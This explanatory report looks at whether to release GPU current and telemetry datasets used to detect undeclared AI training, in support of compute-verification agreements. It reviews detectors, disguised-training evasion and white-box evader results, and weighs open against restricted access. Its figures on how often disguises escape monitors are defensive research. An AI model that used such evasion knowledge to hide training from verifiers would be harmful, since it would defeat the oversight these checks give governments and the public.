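# Open or restricted release of hardware measurements used to verify AI computing

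## What is measured, and what releasing it could help or harm

A computer chip draws electric current in a pattern that depends on the work it is doing. It also warms up, fills its memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Researchers in AI governance want to use these physical effects to check how companies and governments use the specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the outside party that checks what they are doing. A trace is a recording of a physical quantity, such as current, over time. Telemetry is the set of readings that a chip or cluster reports about itself. Building and testing a check takes large collections of both, and whoever makes such a collection has to decide who else may have it. Publishing it lets more people find and fix the method's faults,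 but it may also help an operator cheat, or may reveal information about the operator's business that the check does not need.

### Why an agreement would need outside checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argues that rival companies or countries might all prefer to test their models more carefully, or to avoid building some dangerous kinds of model, and still race ahead because none of them can confirm that the others are holding back. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. But a permitted run and a prohibited one use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so locating the data center does little to show which kind of run is taking place there.

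Shavit proposed a system of inspections. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the operator would keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors would match snapshots from a random sample of chips to the transcripts, while the operator's models and data stayed confidential. Shavit assumes that an operator may gain from breaking a rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Under that assumption, the operator's decision depends heavily on what it can learn about its chances of getting caught, and published data about the checks is one source of that information.

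*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of the options. It divides the verifier's task into confirming that declared uses comply with the rules and confirming that there are no large undeclared uses, on either known or hidden clusters. Six largely independent layers of verification could each do this. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use equipment outside the chips (network taps and analog sensors), and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A power sensor mainly helps detect undeclared work on chips the verifier already knows about, and does not help find secret data centres.

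Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that the technology is immature. They say an operator could probably circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they ask for pilot programmes and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system in order to improve it). Red teams need data to work with, which is a large part of the case for sharing it.

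No agreement or law in force in late 2026 appears to require measurements of this kind. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it relied on the developers' own reports, and the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that calls for partnerships with outside auditors, but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News reported in September in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US government says the two countries also reached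 an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, deals more directly with hardware. It would require a way to track advanced chips, through inspections, company attestations or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 9 December that the annual defence bill had incorporated some of the act's language. Even if Congress passes that language, it would cover only a chip's location and would not require any check of the chip's workload.

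Some proposals go further than the law. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The paper, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nearly any plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, fails if a company can do the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. For now, researchers are collecting measurements before any regime exists that would use them, and the decision to publish is largely theirs.

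### Three kinds of work and four places to measure

Training builds a model. Chips run examples through the model, work backwards through the calculation to find how each of its weights (the model's internal numbers) should change, update the weights, and repeat. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. All other GPU work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, counts here as non-AI work. Several proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but not inference, so the verifier usually needs to determine whether chips that the operator declares to be serving customers are actually training a model.

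Differences in how training and inference use power can help a verifier tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training's backward calculation takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward one, and these operations use energy. On a large cluster, training power also rises and falls about once a second, because the chips compute together at high power, then drop to lower power while they exchange results. Inference has no such shared cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector around the training cycle. A detector is a program that decides from traces or telemetry whether a prohibited workload is running.

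Telemetry is the easiest measurement to collect. Rahman and Tajdari take nine readings a second from a standard NVIDIA software library, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the processor is. None of the readings includes a model's weights or training data. How far a verifier can trust them depends on what the evader, the operator or customer who disguises a prohibited workload as a permitted one, controls. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company controls only its own programs, and the company reads the telemetry from beneath them. An evader who owns the hardware controls all the software that the readings pass through and can forge them or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari therefore have to assume that owners' chips have extra protection that stops anyone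 from altering the readings or injecting false ones. That is a big assumption, because Baker and colleagues give reasons to expect that attackers could break the chip security features now on sale.

A current probe avoids the problem because it belongs to the verifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a Rogowski coil, which clips around a cable and senses changes in current, to sample the auxiliary supply of a single GPU about 200,000 times a second. In this scenario, the operator chooses what software the chip runs but cannot touch the coil, and so cannot rewrite its readings. However, the coil misses any current the card draws through its slot in the computer, and somebody has to guard the probe. A regime that wanted narrow error margins might also need a sensor for every chip, which Baker and colleagues put at millions of devices.

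The facility power meter is further from the chips, on the supply to a rack or a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham think realistic agreements are more likely to include this than a probe on each board, and their method needs only two readings a second. The verifier owns the meter, but the operator owns the power supplies and wiring between it and the chips, which can blur the signal. The meter also measures the combined power of many jobs, and machinery with a rhythm like that of training can cause a false alarm.

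Network taps instead copy digital data as it passes between servers or between chips. The verifier compares a random sample of that traffic with what the declared work should have produced. The operator can defeat the comparison by encrypting the traffic and keeping the key. The most thorough taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The operator has reason to distrust the verifier too, because taps read content and a dishonest verifier could build one to spy on the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source design, scan the finished devices for additions, and physically limit what the devices can send out.

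### What a measurement dataset contains

A working verification scheme would produce at least seven kinds of data, though people speak of releasing "the data" as if it were one thing. Different parties would hold these kinds of data at first.

| Part | What it holds | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelled traces | Current, power or telemetry from undisguised work, with a note of the work that produced each recording | Researchers or the verifier |
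| Recordings of disguised workloads | The same measurements, taken while researchers tried to pass training off as something else | Researchers or the verifier |
| Analysis code | Programs that cut traces into short windows and calculate the features a detector uses | Researchers or the verifier |
| Trained detector and thresholds | The fitted program, with the scores at which it raises an alarm | Researchers or the verifier |
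| Reference recordings | Traces of permitted work on a particular site, for comparison with later activity | The verifier, from the operator's chips |
| Inspection schedules | Which chips or sites inspectors will visit, and when | The verifier |
| Operator records | Logs of users, chips, times, models and data | The operator |

Existing collections are fairly small. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training, all on one type of chip. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine types, 421 of them disguised. Both groups also wrote programs to produce the disguises. These programs are separate from the recordings and would help an evader more directly, because the evader could run them without working out how to disguise anything.

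A detector's threshold is easy to overlook, but anyone who knows it and has the detector knows exactly how much deviation the verifier will let pass. Kimpson's detector gives each five-second window x a score s(x), which rises as the window looks less like the declared work, and flags the window when s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. Kimpson sets τ at the 95th percentile of scores from separate recordings of declared work, so the detector would flag about 5 per cent of the windows in those recordings. This is the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted activity that a detector wrongly flags, and it can be higher or lower on new recordings. Different users will want different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms, while a cloud company would rather not accuse its customers.

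Such a detector is specific to one site because its reference recordings come from the chips under inspection. The recordings are made while the operator controls the work, so a bad reference can cause the detector to stay silent when it should raise an alert. There is also the question of whether the operator should hold a copy of the recordings, which does not arise with ordinary labelled traces.

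Operator records have a different level of sensitivity. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database with a row for every job, listing its owner or the customer's access key, the type of chip, the hours used, the model, the code or data that went in, and, for some inference, the transcript. The companies would publish only totals by category, perhaps every two weeks, and short descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen projects. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

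### Who gains and who loses from release

The harm that people in this field raise first is that release could help evaders. An evader with a copy of the detector can test disguises in private, without risking an alarm, and use only one that works. Researchers call someone who knows the detector's internal workings a white-box evader. Early measurements of how much this knowledge helps are mixed. Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises falls only from 95.2 to 92.2 per cent when they include disguises made with the classifier's help, but the lower average includes a worst case of 43 per cent.

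How much a release helps also depends on who receives it. A government or a large AI company can buy the same GPU, clip a coil to its cable and record as many ordinary traces as it likes, so publishing such traces probably saves it a few weeks and little else. A small cloud customer has fewer resources and might gain more. Neither could easily reproduce the verifier's fitted detector or work out its inspection schedule on its own.

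Release can also expose information about the operator's models and customers. Operator records clearly carry this risk, but traces may also reveal something about a model even though they don't contain its weights. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the pace of the training pulse varies with the size of the model, the number of examples in each step, how the operator spreads the work across chips, and the hardware. A competitor with a long recording from a real data centre might learn when a big run started and something about its scale. Traces that researchers make with open models on a rented chip don't carry this risk, because they contain no secrets.

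A side channel is a physical effect of computing that reveals something about the computation, and it can be used for theft. Rahman and Tajdari cite work from 2022 in which magnetic measurements at a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites *DeepTheft*, a study of how to steal model designs through power readings. The worry is that a public dataset of labelled traces could help someone develop a similar tool and use it on the chips of a company that had no part in the dataset.

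The first benefit to weigh against these harms is independent checking. Because Gargiulo and Kulp had published two detectors, Kimpson could run them on new recordings, and found that they disagreed about the same work. Without the release, nobody outside the original team would have known. A verifier who relied on a secret detector with a similar fault might discover it only after a false accusation, or never.

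Shared data should also yield detectors that work on more kinds of hardware. Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers carried over well from one data-centre chip to another, but those trained on consumer cards often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. No single laboratory owns every model of GPU, let alone a full-size cluster. Data are scarcest at the scale that matters most to an agreement. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested their detector on simulated power data.

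Trust between rivals is the hardest benefit to quantify. If an operator is accused on the basis of a result from a detector it has never examined, it can call the result an error or a pretext, and other governments will have no way to judge. The operator also needs to know that the sensor in its building measures what the verifier says it measures. But in a footnote about software tests, Baker and colleagues note that showing the operator more of the tests might make them easier to cheat. The same is true of a detector, but each inspection regime can decide part by part what to show.

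### Ways of releasing

Open release means publication that anyone can download without approval. It is cheap, it brings in people whom the holder would never have thought to invite, and nobody can take it back. Several arrangements give the holder more control:

- Registered download, where the user gives a name and accepts terms. This leaves a record of who has copies and stops almost no one.
- Download after vetting, which means that the holder checks who an applicant is and what they intend before granting access. Once the copy has left, the holder depends on the applicant's security and good faith.
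- Analysis on the holder's machines. The researcher sends in a program or a question and receives results, while the raw data stays where it is.
- No outside access at all.

Tiered access divides the data into classes and gives each class its own conditions. The holder can also publish only totals, lower the sampling rate, or delay release until the information is out of date, though each of these removes something a researcher might have wanted.

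Analysis on the holder's machines resembles the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues describe for verification. Both sides secure these computers, which take in a great deal of confidential information and release only a little, such as a finding that the operator complied. The UK AI Security Institute has tried related technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to run safety tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. For measurement data, the weak point is the answers, because an evader who can query a detector without limit gains almost as much as from having a copy. The holder would therefore have to restrict and record queries.

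### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what the key would be

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. In computer security, Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. A key makes a good secret because it is short and random, and its owner can quickly replace it if it leaks. A machine's design has none of these properties, and too many people have to know it for it to stay secret.

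Much of a verification scheme is design, including sensor plans, analysis code and the ordinary behaviour of a commercial chip. A determined operator can find out or reproduce all of these, and Baker and colleagues already recommend open designs for the devices. For telemetry, the key could be a literal one, a secret number inside the chip used to sign each reading so that the verifier can recognise a forgery. For inspections, it would be the random draw of chips and dates. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, notes that the bill refers to "periodic" audits and argues that an audit loses its force if the target can prepare for it. A leaked schedule does little harm, because the verifier can draw another.

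A leak of the trained detector does more lasting damage than a leaked key, because a verifier can retrain the detector but the new version will rely on much the same physical features. Reference recordings are no easier to keep secret, at least from the operator, whose own chips produced them. Keeping the threshold private adds some uncertainty for an evader, but an operator who can repeat the declared work and measure its own chips could probably estimate it.

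The comparison with ciphers is also limited, because a good cipher comes with strong reasons to think that nobody can break it without the key, and no workload detector does. If a probe monitors every chip all the time, the verifier has no schedule to keep secret and is protected by the extra computing that a successful disguise requires. In the simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the disguise that escaped detection most often needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result, a figure that comes from small-scale training. An evader would need something like that much extra computing whether or not the detector was public. A detector that works mainly because no evader has yet studied it lacks this protection, so its owner has a real reason to hesitate before publishing it.

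## GPU current recordings published in full

Two sets of electrical current recordings from AI chips are already public. Both come from NVIDIA's H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU, and include training that the researchers had disguised. The researchers were building detectors for use in future agreements on AI. One detector learns from labelled examples of training and the other learns only from permitted work, which affects how much someone could learn about a working check from a public dataset.

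### A library of labelled traces

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power wires of a single H200 NVL GPU. While the GPU repeated one job in a loop, an oscilloscope sampled the coil's output for five seconds at a time, at a nominal 10 million readings a second (10 MHz). They saw little reason to sample faster because a trial recording at 100 MHz had shown that most of the signal lay below 1 MHz.

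The collection covers 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Each model was recorded ten times running inference and ten times in each of three ordinary kinds of training, for a total of 680 traces. The model was reloaded for every recording so that earlier work on the chip would not affect the result. Another 250 traces come from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip, which brings the ordinary set to 930. The 680 disguised traces come from training the same 17 models under four disguises, again ten times each.

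The detector reduces each trace to 30 numbers. Most of them describe how the signal divides between slow and fast variations, and none depends on the absolute strength of the current. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, uses these numbers to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. Training is recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, the step in which the chip rewrites the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits that step, so the chip draws less current than during the calculations around it.

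In their main test, Gargiulo and Kulp scored the detector on models that it had not met during fitting. It labelled 97 per cent of the ordinary traces correctly. That figure needs some context, because 510 of the 930 traces are training and a program that always answered "training" would score 55 per cent. They therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score. For each class c, F1 combines precision P (the share of traces labelled c that really are c) with recall R (the share of real c traces that the detector labels c):

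F1(c) = 2 × P(c) × R(c) / (P(c) + R(c))

The detector's macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955, where 1 is perfect. This is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally however many traces it has.

The conditions were favourable in some respects. The researchers chose settings that ensured every training trace contains at least one complete optimizer update. The inference traces cover only prompt processing, not text generation, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time. All the recordings come from one card, while a large training run spreads a single model over thousands.

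### Detection of disguised training

In the tests with disguises, the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU and the verifier sees only the current. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector recognised, with 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models.

| What the detector had learned from | Three easier disguises | Hardest disguise | Hardest disguise, with an extra rule |
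|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces only | 74–100% | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Ordinary traces and the three disguises not under test | 99–100% | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| Ordinary traces and all four disguises, on other models | 100% | 86–100% | 100% |

Training the detector on other disguises nearly eliminates the gap for three of the four. The detector still often misses the hardest one unless its training includes examples of that disguise, though these can come from different models. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that a new disguise is a bigger problem for the detector than a new model.

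The extra rule searches a trace that looks like inference for the short drop in current that accompanies an optimizer update. Its designers wrote it to counter the hardest disguise, and they set its threshold so that it would not relabel any of the ordinary inference or non-AI traces as training. The lack of extra false alarms on those traces therefore results from how they chose the threshold. The rule may do worse against disguises they have not seen.

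Disguise also slows the evader down. Across the strategies, training throughput (the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed each second) fell by between 28.1 and 69.3 per cent compared with full training of the same model, so a job would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The hardest disguise also restricts how much of the model the training can change, which the throughput figures don't reflect. Kimpson and colleagues used simulations to estimate a stricter measure, the extra computing an evader needs to reach the same quality of model. Their strongest attack escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day.

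### Why the disguised recordings are public

Gargiulo and Kulp offer the recordings as "a dataset for developing and testing stronger evasion mechanisms", and do not present their own four disguises as a comprehensive test. They want later researchers to look for disguises that restrict the evader's training less. As in other red teaming, it is better for a verifier to first encounter a strong disguise in a laboratory than in a data centre.

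The recordings probably add little for an evader, although the stated purpose, taken literally, would serve an evader as well as a verifier. The paper already outlines each strategy and reports how often it worked. The recordings show what disguised training looks like from outside the chip and do not include the programs that produced it. Defenders gain more, since the best results in the table depend on having examples of each disguise. Anyone designing a new detector can now test it on 680 difficult cases without owning an H200.

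So the release looks reasonable for these disguises, most of which the detector already catches. The case for release would be weaker if the recordings were of a disguise that no detector could catch, especially if the programs were published too.

### What a coarser copy would keep

A holder who worries about a full release might consider publishing a less detailed copy. These traces allow a rough test of that idea. At 10 million readings a second, a five-second trace holds 50 million samples. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate in steps, down to one reading for every 256 in the original:

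50,000,000 / 256 ≈ 195,000 samples

Accuracy on the ordinary traces fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent, and macro-F1 from 0.955 to 0.928. The decline was uneven. A 128-fold reduction gave slightly lower accuracy, 92.1 per cent, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

The coarser copy would be much easier to share. If each sample takes two bytes, all 1,610 traces occupy about 160 gigabytes at the full rate and well under one gigabyte after the reduction. But sharing only the coarser copy would do very little to hinder evaders. If a detector can still tell training from inference in that copy, an evader can still use it to check whether a disguise works. Almost all of the signal's power lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the steps of training differ most clearly below 200. To hide the difference between training and inference, a holder would have to remove far more detail,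 which would also spoil the data for defenders.

Coarsening might do more to protect a model's secrets. Some methods for stealing a network's structure from physical signals may depend on fast variations that a coarse copy lacks. The H200 experiment does not settle this, because it measured only how well a detector could identify the class of work, and it used public models, which have no secret structure to protect. An operator would need to try the known extraction methods on coarse traces of a private model before sharing them.

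The reduction also limits research. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on ordinary traces, so their results don't cover its effect on the detection of disguises. Users cannot restore detail that the publisher has removed, but they can reduce a full recording themselves. Kimpson downloaded all 1,610 traces, reduced them to 200,000 readings a second and refitted the detector with a slightly different list of features. Accuracy was 91 per cent and macro-F1 was 0.891, both lower than the original results.

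Reducing a recording's sampling rate makes fast variations reappear as false slow ones unless a filter removes them first. The downloaded traces went through such a filter, but Kimpson's own recordings did not, so features above roughly 10,000 cycles a second differ between the two datasets. Anyone who publishes a copy with a reduced sampling rate should therefore document the filter as well as the rate.

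A publisher can also release both raw and aggregated data. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the US national laboratory NLR, includes both kinds of file for power use during training and inference on the laboratory's supercomputer. It is meant to help people plan energy supplies and buildings. The public can therefore get labelled power data of this general kind whether or not verification researchers release their own.

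### A detector that learns only permitted work

Labelled examples of training are useful only if they resemble what an evader will do. In November 2026 Kimpson tested a detector that does not need such examples. The operator declares what a GPU will run, the verifier records the GPU's current during that work, and the detector flags later current that looks different from the recording. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described this approach, called the signature check, in an earlier report, but Kimpson found no previous experiment that tried it with signals measured outside the chip.

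The dataset holds 23.4 hours of current recordings from 62 runs, again on one H200 NVL, compared with about 2.2 hours for the five-second traces. Long recordings matter because a real evader could start and stop in the middle of hours of honest work. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all with one language model of 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

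The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each five-second window from the rest. A window that is separated after only a few cuts is unusual and gets a high score. The detector is trained only on declared work.

This detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings it had not learned from, raising an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm.

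The false-alarm figure is limited evidence of how the monitor performs on a working GPU, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and served requests for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm in that half hour, but a test that short is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. If every chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, and inspectors would need some way to combine or filter them.

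All 188 episodes also used the same one of the five disguises, and the recordings do not include the disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector. None of the five disguises adapted to the detector. An evader that did adapt might need to change little to escape detection, because the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored only just above the threshold.

An alarm from this detector means the GPU ran something undeclared, but not necessarily training. When Kimpson tested the detector with undeclared non-AI work, it was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded the results. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not itself prove a violation.

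### The reference recording

With a detector of this kind, the recordings of permitted work effectively are the detector. This makes publication less risky in one way, because Kimpson's dataset gives outsiders the method and one laboratory's reference recording, but no other site's detector. By contrast, anyone with labelled traces and a published recipe can rebuild a classifier, so withholding the fitted program achieves little once both are released. Kimpson rebuilt the two Gargiulo and Kulp classifiers that disagreed about the same work. The one fitted to disguised traces flagged every window of honest prompt-reading as training, while the one fitted to ordinary traces flagged only 2.4 per cent of them but missed one disguised run completely.

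Those results also suggest that public recordings cannot replace recordings from the site. Kimpson made a new set of labelled traces to the published design, using the same GPU and probe as in the main experiment. A classifier fitted to these traces caught 0.6 per cent of the hardest disguised run, while classifiers fitted to the main recordings, which included the declared work, caught all of it. Public data can help researchers choose features and compare methods, but a verifier still has to record the operator's normal work at the site.

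The site's reference recording is therefore the most important data in the scheme. It needs some secrecy because an outsider with a copy could fit the same detector and might learn how the operator serves its customers. But secrecy gives little protection against the operator, whose own chips produced the recording, and a wrong recording is a greater risk to the verifier than a leaked one.

Some errors in the reference are obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the GPU sat idle. Corruption is harder to spot. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An honest mistake can have a similar effect. With one incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on the declared work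 it watched.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the operator is complying. The verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking whether it raises an alarm. The monitor that missed every episode flagged 0.17 per cent of such training, while a working one flagged all of it, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But ordinary training looks very different from declared work, so a monitor that detects it may still miss subtler training. Kimpson advises verifiers to use tests that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. Verifiers therefore need examples of disguised training to test the signature check, even if not to fit it, which gives public collections of such examples a further use.

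Kimpson also wants inspectors to witness the recording over several days, under conditions in which the operator cannot train models. A detector fitted to about four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The reference recording must also cover every kind of work the operator declares. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of customers would have far more to record than the one small model in the experiment, which does not show how the cost would grow.

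Once the recording exists, both sides can keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Neither side can then swap the recording without the other being able to detect it. But the hash cannot show what the GPU was really doing during the recording. Kimpson points out that inspectors of nuclear warheads have a related problem when they must establish that the warhead they use as a template is genuine.

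### Terms of use and access to the test chips

Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset is on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, and Kimpson's is on Zenodo, a public research repository. Both papers describe the data as released or open, but neither names a licence or states any conditions for downloading. Users need a licence to know whether they may redistribute the traces or use them in a commercial detector. Without clear terms, a company that builds verification equipment would have reason to be cautious.

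The papers document the recordings well. Gargiulo and Kulp list every model and non-AI workload, the number of recordings and the batch sizes. They also state that the inference traces involve no text generation, and a user who missed this could badly misjudge what a detector fitted to the data can do. Kimpson gives the dataset a version number, identifies the exact version used for the results, and has published the analysis code with scripts that regenerate every figure and table. Kimpson also fixed the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's data and checked the hash of each file, so another researcher could repeat the comparison on identical data.

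Both studies used an H200 NVL hosted by Amodo Design, whose Side Channel Cloud offers GPUs with sensors attached for security research. Amodo also runs its own verification experiments, and its *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator can prove that it has erased a computer's memory. MATS's *ISL*, an advertisement for a research fellowship under Kulp, offers fellows access to Side Channel Cloud and the chance to add new equipment. Applicants need research experience and some university-level study of a technical subject. The advertisement and the two papers don't state terms for anyone else to use the hardware.

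The terms for access to the instrumented GPU could matter more than the terms for the files. Someone with time on the GPU can change a disguise, record it and try again, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. Kimpson's detector has yet to face this kind of adaptive test. The same equipment can also be used for theft. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, another advertisement for a project under the same mentor, describes a data-centre GPU with an oscilloscope and an electromagnetic probe, and invites fellows to try to extract users' prompts or a model's weights from the signals.

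Restricting the platform would mainly slow people who cannot get a suitable GPU elsewhere, since the sensor is cheap. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for further detection experiments, budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil and $900 for each of six consumer graphics cards. But recordings from these cards may not represent data-centre chips, so a researcher without an H200 still needs the public traces or someone else's test bench.

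## A training detector tested against an evader who knows it

The H200 experiments show little about how much an evader gains from knowing how a detector works internally, partly because Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in their telemetry study, published in June 2026, by giving an evader full access to their classifier and measuring how often the classifier still worked. Their results are the best available estimate of how much a published detector would help an evader, but the most quoted figures describe evaders in quite different situations.

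### The classifier

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine signals once a second: power, temperature, memory in use, processor activity, memory activity, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Reading these signals does not measurably slow the work.

The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training (about half of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were non-AI work. The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip, and some runs used eight GPUs at once. The classifier splits each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features from each window, such as averages, trends and repeating patterns. A random forest then classifies each window as containing training or not.

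The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It missed 1.1 per cent of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. The test runs were not used to fit the classifier, but other runs of the same disguise could have been. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives 98.2 per cent as the average for unfamiliar disguises. This appears to be a mistake, because Rahman and Tajdari's own average for those is 92.2 per cent.

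Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was above 99 per cent whichever model they left out. A regulator could therefore use one classifier at many sites, but an evader with a copy could also test its evasion methods on its own chips and expect much the same result elsewhere.

### Five rounds of attack and retraining

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses and measured how many it caught. They then refitted the classifier on examples that included the new disguises, sometimes adding features. The rounds produced 20 families of disguise. In the fifth round, the evader could examine the classifier from the fourth. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, from the hardest disguise in each round to the easiest.

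| Round | Before refitting | After refitting on other disguises only | After refitting on this disguise too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, white-box evader | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

By the fourth round, the best new disguise escaped the classifier only 29 per cent of the time. With access to the classifier's internal workings, the evader escaped up to 94 per cent of the time. This increase is the clearest evidence that access helps an evader. It may understate how much access helps, because the same two researchers built the classifier and designed the disguises, so the evader in the earlier rounds already knew a good deal about the classifier.

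The 43–87 per cent range applies to a weaker evader, such as an operator with an out-of-date copy of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari designed the white-box disguises against the fourth-round classifier, then tested them on a later version trained on other disguises. They did not let the evader try again with the new version. They say more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether resistance keeps improving or whether an evader with the current version can always win.

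The gap between 6 and 43 per cent is a reason for a publisher to treat current and retired versions of a detector differently. Releasing a retired version would let outsiders study its faults while harming the verifier less than releasing the current one. The evidence for the size of that gap is thin, though. The 43 per cent is an average over three variants of a single family of disguise. The other white-box family, with eight variants, averaged 87 per cent, about the same as one family from the third round, whose designers did not have white-box access.

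The family that was hardest to detect may also owe much of its success to the weak signal its kind of training leaves. The corresponding disguise was also the hardest for the H200 current detector to catch. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a version of this disguise designed without access to the classifier, so their results cannot show how much of the evasion came from knowing the classifier and how much from the workload being hard to detect.

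The 100 per cent figures for familiar disguises are probably slightly too high. In the test of the whole collection, the classifier missed some training windows even though it had learned from similar runs. All four disguises that spread training over several GPUs come from the fourth round, before the evader had white-box access. The tests therefore don't cover an evader with both white-box access and a cluster, which is the most important case for an agreement because large training runs need many GPUs.

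### Is the white-box case a disaster or the normal case?

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Yet they also invite other researchers to attack the classifier and publish whatever defeats it. The two positions are compatible if publishing an attack helps the defender more than the evader, and the classifier's high detection rate for familiar disguises gives some support to that idea. But the defender can learn this way only from attacks that are reported, and a real evader who found a good disguise would have good reason to keep it secret.

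Accounts differ on what is already public. Rahman and Tajdari describe the classifier as released, and they offer source code for every workload, including the disguised ones. But the developer of WorkloadTruth, a separate monitoring tool that builds on their work, writes that the trained model and dataset "were never published". If the developer is right, outsiders have the programs that disguise training but lack the recordings and fitted classifier that would help them detect it. A cautious publisher would more likely have released the recordings and withheld the programs.

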